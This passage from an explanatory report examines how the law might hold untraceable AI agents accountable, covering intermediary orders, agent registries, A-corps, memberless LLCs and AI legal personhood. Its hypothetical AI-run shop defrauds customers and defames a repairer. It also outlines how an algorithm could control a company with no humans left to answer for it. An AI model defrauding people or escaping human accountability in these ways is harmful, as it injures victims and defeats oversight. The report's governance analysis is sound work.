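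The ruling has less effect on code that somebody can still change. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* says the court's reasoning would not seem to apply to a DAO that keeps some control over its service. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* says developers who make a DAO's contracts upgradable, as some legislation requires, may bring those contracts back within the Treasury's power.

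An AI agent should be easier to stop than Tornado Cash. The Ethereum network keeps a smart contract available without any particular company hosting it, but an agent built on a large AI model needs a lot of computing power from somewhere. Both the server and the money in the agent's wallet can be owned. The closest parallel to Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts is an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, because its developer can't recall the copies. A government could still act against anyone who used a copy unlawfully.

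*Van Loon* did not protect Tornado Cash's developers from prosecution. Alexey Pertsev received a 64-month prison sentence in May 2024 for laundering $1.2 billion, according to Unlock Blockchain. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. People who give up control of an AI agent could likewise still face charges for building or promoting it.

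### Hosts, payment firms and domain registrars

Even if nobody can identify the deployer, US law can often reach the companies that keep an agent online and move its money:

| Intermediary | What the law allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Website or cloud host | A court can order it to identify a customer, and an injunction can bind a host that knowingly helps a defendant to violate it | The customer may have given a false name, or the agent may move to a host abroad |
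| Bank or cryptocurrency exchange | It must generally verify customers' identities, and a court can freeze an account | The agent may keep its money in a private wallet |
| Stablecoin issuer | The GENIUS Act of 2025 requires issuers licensed under it to be able to freeze tokens on a lawful order | Bitcoin and ether have no issuer to carry out an order |
| Domain registrar or registry | A court can order it to disable a domain, and a trademark owner who can't find the domain's owner can sue over the domain name itself | The agent can register another name |

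Microsoft used this approach in 2010 against the unknown operators of Waledac, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. A federal court in Virginia ordered the company that ran the .com registry to cut off 277 domain names. The same kind of order could take the fake parts shop offline.

It is harder to use the law against intermediaries when the problem is what an agent writes. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that section 230 protected Yelp from an order to remove reviews that a lower court had found defamatory. So if an untraceable agent falsely accuses a repairer of theft, the repairer could win in court and still see the accusation online. The EU's Digital Services Act is more helpful, because a host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act promptly. The Act also requires online marketplaces to collect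 identity details from the businesses that sell on them.

These powers are better at stopping an agent than at compensating its victims. The shop's customers might get their $30,000 back if the money reached an exchange that could freeze it in time. Identity checks by cloud providers would also help, because a fraudster can replace a domain name more cheaply than computing power. The US Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers in January 2024.

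### Agent identifiers and registries

An identifier could link an agent to a responsible person before anything goes wrong. *How to Count AIs* calls this "thin" identity and compares it to banks' customer checks. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent registry that ties each AI system to at least one identified legal person, along with a way to revoke an agent's authority. The registry in the AI AGENT Act is another version of the idea.

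In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes encouraging registration by offering limited liability, which caps what owners can lose. Courts could remove the cap if owners abused it. The offer might attract honest businesses, but it could leave victims worse off than they are now unless each registered agent also had insurance or a minimum amount of money behind it.

The person behind the fake parts shop would either not register or register under a stolen identity. A registry would help only if hosts, payment firms and platforms refused to deal with unregistered agents and verified the identities of registered ones. Even then, an agent could pose as a human customer. Strict checks would burden hobbyists and people with good reasons to stay anonymous, so it makes sense to start with agents that handle other people's money.

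### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib) argues that finding the human behind an agent is not enough, because people can't fully control their agents. It proposes that the law deter the agents directly. This requires "thick" identity, a way of separating AI agents into stable units with consistent goals, so that a penalty affects the one that misbehaved.

One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) explains that the government would issue each A-corp a secure digital key and that its human owners would have to disclose their identities. An act would count as the company's only if it carried a certificate from the key. The owners would give the key to an AI manager, which could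 grant other agents narrower permissions.

Arbel and colleagues reason that an agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal, so it would avoid conduct that might lose the A-corp's assets. It would also be careful about sharing control with agents that might waste those assets. A-corps whose agents worked against each other would eventually run out of money, leaving the A-corps whose agents had more consistent goals.

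This argument assumes an agent that plans far ahead. An agent that exists for 20 minutes to find a door seal has little reason to protect a company's future. *The Static Agent Assumption* objects that the proposal treats AI agents as more stable over time than they are. For example, if a developer replaced the model inside an A-corp, a fine for the old model's conduct would fall on the new one.

The plan for thin identity is more convincing because it doesn't depend on what AI agents want. If the parts shop were an A-corp, its customers could look up its owners and sue the company by name. The customers would still lose their money if the company had no assets and the owners had not been careless. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and propose making registration compulsory in high-stakes fields such as finance and healthcare.

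### Companies with no human members

Existing law may already let an AI agent control a company. LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities*, describes a 2014 argument by the law professor Shawn Bayern that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company (LLC). In outline:

1. A person forms an LLC.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that requires the LLC to do whatever the algorithm decides.
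3. The person leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The last step is the most doubtful because, under a uniform act many states have adopted, an LLC generally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Two LLCs might avoid this by owning each other, but a court could treat that as a sham. An ordinary Delaware corporation is less suitable because its directors must be human.

LoPucki fears that companies under algorithmic control would do best in crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage. A single state could not easily prevent this, because states compete for company registrations and companies can move. The state might not even know that the humans behind a company had left. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the US from reporting their owners to the federal government.

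On May 29, 2026, Argentine President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to allow "automated companies" run by AI. Such a company would be liable for harm its agents cause and would have "Automatizada" in its name. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post objects that without a registry, keys or disclosure of owners, victims could not tell which company's agent had harmed them.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reported that the bill still required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. In August, while the bill was in a Senate committee, the government promised to strengthen the rules by requiring a responsible natural or legal person, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). However, a "legal person" can be another company, and a company with no assets would give victims very little.

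### Limited legal personhood for AI

A more radical option is to make the AI agent itself a legal person with limited rights and duties. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering the status of "electronic persons" for some robots, but the EU did not adopt it. The practical argument for legal personhood is that victims could sue an agent with its own assets after its deployer had disappeared. The law already treats companies as legal persons, so a legal person need not be human or conscious.

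The main danger is that humans would use the agent to shield themselves from liability. A deployer could give it $100 and leave it liable for the $30,000 claim. Experts interviewed in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (Pessarini, 2026) made a similar objection to Argentina's bill, warning of a laboratory of artificial impunity. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration and revocable credentials would make them easier to control.

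Idaho and Utah have ruled out personhood for AI, and North Dakota excluded AI from its general legal definition of a person in 2023. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further by barring AI from owning property or managing a company. A ban on AI personhood alone would not clearly prevent Bayern's arrangement, because the legal person would be the LLC, not the software. It might not prevent A-corps either, for the same reason.

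Reaching an agent's assets also doesn't require treating the agent as a legal person. Maritime law has long let creditors sue a ship when its owner is far away, and US forfeiture law lets the government bring a case against money linked to a crime. If investigators can find and freeze the fake shop's wallet, the government can seek the $30,000 this way.
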